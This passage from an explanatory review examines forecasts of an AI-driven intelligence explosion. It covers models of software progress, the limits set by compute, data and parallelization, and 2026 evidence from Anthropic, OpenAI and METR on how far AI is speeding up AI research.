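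Forethought estimates that AI learning could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude after matching human learning. People die before they can learn from as much data as their brains could use, and even an AI researcher spends only part of the day learning about AI. Textbooks and lectures could be much better. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each connection adjusts itself using only nearby information, whereas a computer can update an entire network at once. Multiplying the estimated gains from these sources gave an upper figure of fourteen orders of magnitude, which Forethought cut to ten because some of the gains might overlap.

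Even six orders of magnitude would be far more than anyone has observed. Cunningham and colleagues reported a 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2, which is slightly less than three. The estimate gives some reason to think the first strong AI would not already be close to the ceiling, but the individual numbers are mostly guesses.

The height of the ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Under this rule, Chan and colleagues' example gives a less dramatic result. If the ceiling is six tenfold improvements away, r falls below 1 after about six doublings, and progress peaks at about 2.7 times its starting pace. If it is sixteen tenfold improvements away, the peak is just over ten times the starting pace. Forethought acknowledges that r might instead fall sharply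 early on or stay high until software is almost at its limit.

### Simulating the whole process

Forethought combines the initial jump in pace, the value of r and the distance to the ceiling in one simulation. The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The number of chips stays fixed.

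Forethought calculates that 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make software progress about 15 times as fast. The increase is far less than 900-fold because the copies would duplicate some of each other's work and compete for the same chips. The calculation uses a λ of 0.6 and assumes that labour and computing power each account for half of software progress. The extra researchers alone would make progress 2.8 times as fast, and the faster thinking, which avoids the duplication, would multiply that by 5.5.

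Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would speed up overall AI progress by between twofold and twentyfold. Their average was fivefold, which corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software if software accounts for half of all progress. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the result was 28-fold. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It chose somewhat cautious numbers because earlier AI systems would probably have already found many of the easy improvements.

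Its range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It reached that median by adjusting the computer vision estimate in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after training (multiply by 1.45) | About 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | About 3 |
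| Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that become available at each new scale of hardware (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its ceiling by 2030 (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held the level of ability fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months.

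The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. A small change to any of these adjustments can move r across the threshold. For example, the factor of 2 in the first adjustment is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead of 2 would leave r at about 1.0.

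Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump at about 60%. That probability follows from the range it chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, about 58% of that range lies above 1. If the range had the same width but a median of 1.0, the probability would be 50%. The 60% is a reasonable summary of Forethought's judgement about r, but it adds no evidence beyond the estimates and adjustments used to choose the range.

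Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges and recorded how much progress occurred in the fastest year or the fastest four months.

| Amount of AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The years in the table count progress from both software and computing power, so matching three of them through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at its usual rate.

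In a typical run, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With the median values, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, but the second doubling takes about 97% as long as the first. By the time software has completed a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and its ceiling, r has fallen below 1 and progress is slowing. Fitting ten years of progress into one year usually requires a high r and a distant ceiling as well as a large initial jump.

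The main simulation assumes that the jump happens all at once, although AI is already speeding up research to some extent. In another version, the speed-up builds over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. But that version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, since software has had less time to improve, and Forethought thinks these inputs probably explain the difference. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model hardly changes the results. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers and suggests reading them to one significant figure at most. Its firmest conclusion is that 30 years of progress in a single year would require either about 30 tenfold improvements in efficiency, which is far beyond even its highest ceiling, or a completely new approach to AI.

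## Limits set by experiments, computing power and time

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Forethought's simulation allowed for this by assuming that labour and computing power each account for half of software progress. But if the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, the pace of software progress depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

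### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Careful researchers can design better tests, pick the most promising ones and run them on a small scale. Sceptics reply that each idea eventually needs a large, expensive experiment. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its computing power per researcher. Researchers and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

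The standard formula for combining computing power K and labour L, when both start at 1 and are equally important, is

research effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens to research effort when a company gains researchers but no chips.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | 1 million times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
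| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 |

If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers can do more than double the company's research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion that comes from software alone. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs are equally important, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, adding researchers soon stops helping, and an explosion can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

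One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the estimate is based on how far the companies shifted towards it. The result was a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

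They then measured computing power differently. Realistic experiments may need to get larger as models do, so they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. This gave a σ of −0.10. A value below zero is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs almost perfect complements.

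The same data can support both results. Suppose the price of a computation falls by a factor of ten while the leading models come to need 100 times as many computations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing power, it may be buying more computation because each unit is cheaper, or it may be paying the higher price of experiments because its researchers cannot do without them.

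It isn't clear which measure is right. The data for the first are better, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they used a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in the same year OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if it had stayed the same, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

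The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow as models grow. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve these predictions. But a one-off improvement would not be enough. If researchers learned to rely on experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 times as many but would then be short of computing power again. Better algorithms would not solve the problem either, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

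### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI makes 90 of those days' work instantaneous. The other ten days remain, so the project finishes only ten times sooner. Making AI even better at the tasks it already does would not help. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to scientific research:

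speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S),

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and S is how many times faster AI does it. If f is 90% and S is 30, the speed-up is 7.7. However large S becomes, it cannot exceed 10.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used the same arithmetic to get a minimum speed-up, because he assumed that extra AI work on the automated tasks would partly make up for the shortage of human work on the others. In Duraisamy's formula, the same number is a maximum because the project needs a fixed amount of each task.

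The same problem can arise within an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two algorithms, only the first of which AI helps to improve. If each uses half of the computing power and AI makes the first 100 times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. Progress is fast at first and then stalls until AI can improve the second algorithm too. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes few resources. Checking whether a finished model runs faster, for example, takes far fewer resources than testing a new neural network design.

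The main reply is that people's share of the work may keep shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times and then to 40 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. In the model, the share of research tasks that AI can do rises as AI advances but never reaches 100%.

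How much this helps depends on how quickly the share shrinks. If it halves each time AI software doubles in quality, the maximum speed-up doubles. If each doubling only cuts it from 10% to 9%, the maximum rises by just 11%, and the difficulty of finding new ideas could easily grow faster than that. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

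In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that how much AI speeds up progress in a field, from cancer treatment to software design, depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. An AI that does very well on the tasks it automates could therefore transform one field and barely affect another.

### The time each round takes

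Even if AI did all the work and had enough chips, each system would need time to build its successor. Ord calls this the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth could approach infinity as a particular date nears, which would appear on a graph as a vertical asymptote.

The growth equation that economists use heads for infinity whenever r is above 1, but Ord's logarithmic example accelerates forever without doing so. In its simplest form, it is

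dA/dt = A · log A.

If A starts at 10, it reaches 100 after about 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after another 0.69 and 100 million after another 0.69. The number of zeros doubles each time, whereas exponential growth would add a fixed number, so A eventually exceeds every exponential.

For any equation dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value upwards. If f(A) is A², the integral is finite and growth has an asymptote. If f(A) is A · log A, the integral is infinite, so growth has no asymptote. Few equations fall between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote, so Ord would have considered such cases little more than a curiosity if research were a smooth process.

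AI systems improve in rounds. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of each round approaches zero quickly enough.

If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If the second round instead takes half of the first round's time, the third takes a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, ten rounds take about 18 months and 100 take about 31 months. The time per round still approaches zero, but too slowly for infinitely many rounds to fit into any finite period.

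The size of each improvement matters little to whether A reaches infinity. On the slower schedule, A would never reach it even if every round multiplied A by 2^A, while on the faster one A would reach it even if every round added only the same small amount.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced method of making chips could take decades, and improving how developers train a model takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but those improvements should soon run out if the model itself stays the same.

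Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time. If each round doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year with three-month rounds and about 4,000-fold with one-month rounds. Ord's result rules out infinite growth but allows an intelligence explosion. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as machines replace people and the generation time falls, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off near a ceiling.

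Some measures of ability could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if a system stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes would become infinite. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, since an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

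Chan and colleagues think training runs are probably the most important delay, since they can currently take three months or more. Developers could avoid this delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training. They could also make training more efficient, but that shortens the runs only if they don't use the whole gain to train a more capable model.

Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. The results of Forethought's simulation hardly changed when it accounted for training time, but that depends on its other assumptions.

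### Work that cannot happen all at once

Dividing work among more researchers helps only if they can do different parts of it at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. To double its productivity, engineers would have to find possible changes, make them, test them and probably repeat the process several times, which they could not do in ten minutes however many of them there were.

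The usual growth equation has no such limit. It allows for some duplicated work, but it implies that enough researchers could speed up progress by any amount. For example, if a doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the exponent λ is 0.6, about 14 million times as many researchers could complete it in ten minutes.

Trammell proposes a second quantity, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Anthropic's software for managing teams of AI agents is one example. An accurate computer model of the robot factory would be another, because engineers could test many changes at once. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but full automation of AI research could reverse that.

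If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising. In this model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion from software alone.

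A company with plenty of chips still could not try every possible model at once. Even if every parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and the best choice often depends on earlier results. Training is also partly sequential, with each step needing the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires faster chips or better methods.

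AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can easily share code and experimental results. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, developers would have to keep improving parallelization technology, which is itself a research problem.

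Trammell also thinks AI could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies. Each copy could become more intelligent or develop better judgement about which experiments to run. Developers might eventually make the copies more varied than a human team. He still expects automation to lead to an explosion, but he doubts that existing models can predict when it will happen.

Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far they get in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents start duplicating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

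### When the data have to come from the world

Developers could also run short of data. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People can write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system already better than they are.

Better methods could reduce the amount of data a system needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress has worked by letting systems learn more from the same data. Models can also learn from their own attempts where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research.

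Checking an answer in biology can take far longer. Suppose an AI has to grow cells for two weeks to test each hypothesis about a disease. It can run 26 rounds of tests a year. With a larger laboratory, it could test 1,000 hypotheses in each round, but no amount of computing power would make the cells grow faster. An AI that already understood biology very well might need fewer rounds, but it would have to get that understanding from somewhere. Ord suspects that in fields where no program can score answers reliably, today's methods could stop improving even with unlimited computing power.

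AI might therefore improve rapidly at designing AI while improving slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help to produce goods and services. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to accelerate. The researchers consider this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including mathematics and much of programming, and the skills might eventually be useful elsewhere. But rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency would not by themselves show that AI was about to transform medicine or manufacturing.

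### Slower loops through chips and revenue

AI could ease the limits on experiments and computing power by helping to produce more chips. It could design better chips, improve the machines that make them or operate robots that build factories. Chan and colleagues note that AI already assists with chip design. These loops are slower than the software loop, because a company can use a better AI system in its research almost immediately, while chip factories take years to build.

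Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* argues that the slower feedback loops are more likely to keep progress accelerating. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being enough by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and producing more chips about 80%. The paper explains these numbers only in qualitative terms, so they are best read as a ranking. The ranking makes sense, since building more factories of the same kind doesn't require new ideas.

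In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual AI companies. In their model, loops that would each fade on their own can sustain themselves together. Progress accelerates if the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1: better algorithms, spending on training and data, and spending on research computing. With invented strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 1.1, though better algorithms alone would contribute only 0.6.

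Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model two feedback loops together. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. In their simulation, which assumes full automation of software research but only 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

The 5% figure means that a small amount of automation in other sectors may be enough once AI does all the software research. But the six-year date comes from a simple simulation, and Ord's argument applies to its literal result. Growth could not become infinite while a new generation of chips still took some minimum time to design and manufacture. The simulation is better evidence that growth could accelerate over several years than that it would reach any particular level by the sixth year.

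Companies' computing power also keeps growing while they automate research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that kept its share of the total could run about 36 times as many experiments of a given size after three years. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to its largest models, and it keeps devoting the same share of its chips to ever larger training runs, it can't run any more experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth in computing power.

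The revenue loop depends mainly on broad capabilities, because customers pay for work they need done. An AI company whose systems improved quickly at optimising algorithms and slowly at everything else might save money on computing, but it would have little extra revenue to spend on more chips.

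## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies publish figures for the share of research work that AI does and for uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output or speed. Occasionally they also publish figures for the resulting pace of progress. The share can rise a lot while the pace barely changes, so a high share is not proof of fast progress.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, including 25 hours of writing code. If AI writes 80% of the code, it saves the researcher 20 hours, but checking its work takes ten. The project now takes 90 hours, an uplift of 1.11. If labour and computing power each account for half of software progress, as Forethought assumed, software improves about 5% faster. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, AI as a whole improves less than 3% faster.

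The same 80% could also mean a large speedup. If coding took 80 of the 100 hours and the code needed no checking, the project would take 36 hours. The uplift would be 2.8, and software would improve 67% faster. Estimating how much AI speeds up progress from its share of the work requires knowing how long that work used to take, how much new work the AI creates and what else progress depends on.

### How much of the work AI does

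Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would presumably have left most of the errors unfixed, so the fixes don't put it four years ahead.

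Checking code takes up some of the time that AI saves in writing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now reviews every proposed change too. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website, which is useful but not yet enough to replace human review.

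Anthropic's second figure covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

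According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each one every month. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the 26% depends heavily on what a rater counts as leading rather than collaborating.

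Shirin Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done, and the tasks AI leads may not be the ones that hold up progress. Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks shows AI already leading in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, what to release and how to divide the computing power.

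OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The time people spend intervening reduces the uplift.

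### What agents can do by themselves

AI agents do best when a program can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The test covers one small program with a fixed goal, so the result does not mean that AI research as a whole has become 52 times faster.

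In a less structured test, Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

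Agents have done worse without a score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail at such work.

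Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's answer to be better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the test is weak evidence of whether Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The rise is more informative, because all the models faced the same moments.

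### What happens to a researcher's output

The best way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to randomly choose the tasks on which they may use it, then compare how long tasks take with and without it. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. They were 19% slower with AI, although they thought it had made them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on software they already knew well. The more lasting lesson is that developers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

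METR began a second trial to see how things had changed, but couldn't complete it as planned because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were not submitting some tasks for this reason. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she is only willing to do the second half without AI, and so submits only those tasks, the trial will show no effect. Some posts reported that the second trial showed an 18% productivity boost. METR considered its data too compromised for a reliable estimate, but thought the true effect was probably larger than the one it measured.

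Without trials, researchers have had to rely on surveys. The median technical worker in a survey by METR (2026) said that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. Respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is for about the same period as the trial that found a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the people were different, but the developers in the trial had also believed that AI made them faster.

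The highest estimates come from inside Anthropic. In March 2026 the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

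Another way to estimate uplift is to start from the eightfold increase in code. METR (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and uses a standard economic formula in which

uplift = M^β,

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. Other standard formulas give between 2.75 and 2.91, or between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

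The narrow ranges make the estimate look more certain than it is, because they are all calculated as if output really grew eightfold. METR warns that AI may write wordier code than people. If it uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, output really grew fourfold and the uplift is 2. If researchers spent only a quarter of their time coding, the uplift from an eightfold increase would be 1.7. The uplift could also be higher than estimated, because the formula leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job.

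Most estimates for 2026 lie between 1.4 and 4, and none comes from a completed trial. The upward trend is better supported than any particular value, because the survey answers, the amount of code and the developers' reluctance to work without AI all changed in the same direction.

### Whether the pace has changed

For most of 2026 there was little sign of a faster pace. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, put the company's overall speed-up well short of twofold. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found no sustained doubling. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September, used OpenAI's charts to argue that the company's models' scores on real research tasks had stayed flat. The ECI also remained on its steady trend.

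The newest measurement, by contrast, suggests that Anthropic's progress has sped up. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's account of the report, which METR published on 5 November, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI until October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since then, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's latest system card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

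METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of AI's effect came from assisting researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

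The estimate of the earlier pace is a weak point. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, part of its later progress was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. But if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

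A doubled pace is also hard to reconcile with the surveys. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calculated from METR's findings that AI alone had raised the pace about 1.7 times. If labour accounts for half of software progress and software for half of AI progress, as in the example at the start of this section, that would require software to improve 2.4 times as fast, and so an uplift of almost six. Even Anthropic's staff reported less than that in March. Their uplift may have grown by October, or labour may matter more than Forethought assumed. Benchmark scores may also depend most on the kinds of work that AI speeds up most.

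Commentators at the publication Scheme point out that METR's report also can't distinguish between two accounts of what comes next. After a one-time jump, progress at Anthropic could continue at the new pace. Or each improvement could be speeding up the next, in which case the pace will keep rising. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

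### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research for the acceleration to be self-sustaining. The feedback loop is strong enough if a gain of one ECI point leads, through more research effort and better algorithms, to a further gain of more than one point. The condition is

a × b × c > 1,

where a is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort, b is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

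They set a at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, companies' staff and their chips for experiments were all roughly tripling every year. (a is similar to r, but it counts chips as well as people as research effort.) They set c at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition then becomes b > 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

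To estimate b, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at that time and used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the threshold, so they concluded that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though b seemed to be rising.

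Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It refers to Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and describes people's output, which is only part of research effort. The threshold relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but more recent estimates go as high as tenfold a year. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' method to different inputs.

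| Change to the inputs | Threshold per ECI point | Estimate per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| The true uplift is 2, not 4 | 15% | 4% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |

In the third row, the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The fourth row is also plausible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may be growing faster than threefold. No company publishes what share of its research budget it spends on running AI, which is one of the figures needed to choose between the rows.

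An average over 16 points can also hide changes in the gain per point. If the first eight points raised productivity 1.5 times and the last eight raised it a further 2.7 times, the average gain per point would still be 9%, but each of the last eight would have added about 13%. Chan and colleagues likewise think productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing at the same time. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the METR report with two others, also worked on the calibration, so the two results are not fully independent.

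### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Researchers at AI companies can see things that outsiders can't, though they also have reasons to exaggerate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview and spoke to the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the rise in the automation figures.

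Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar route to it: AI would first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and eventually do whole projects alone. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical constraints. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

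Most people at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement alone, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. In 15 interviews, the researcher distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Agents' strong results on problems with a score and the outcomes of the two unscored projects have since fit that expectation.

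Some interviewees at the companies thought academics were sceptical because they had not seen the progress first-hand. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and so have an incentive to overpromise. Both explanations could be true, and people who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company.

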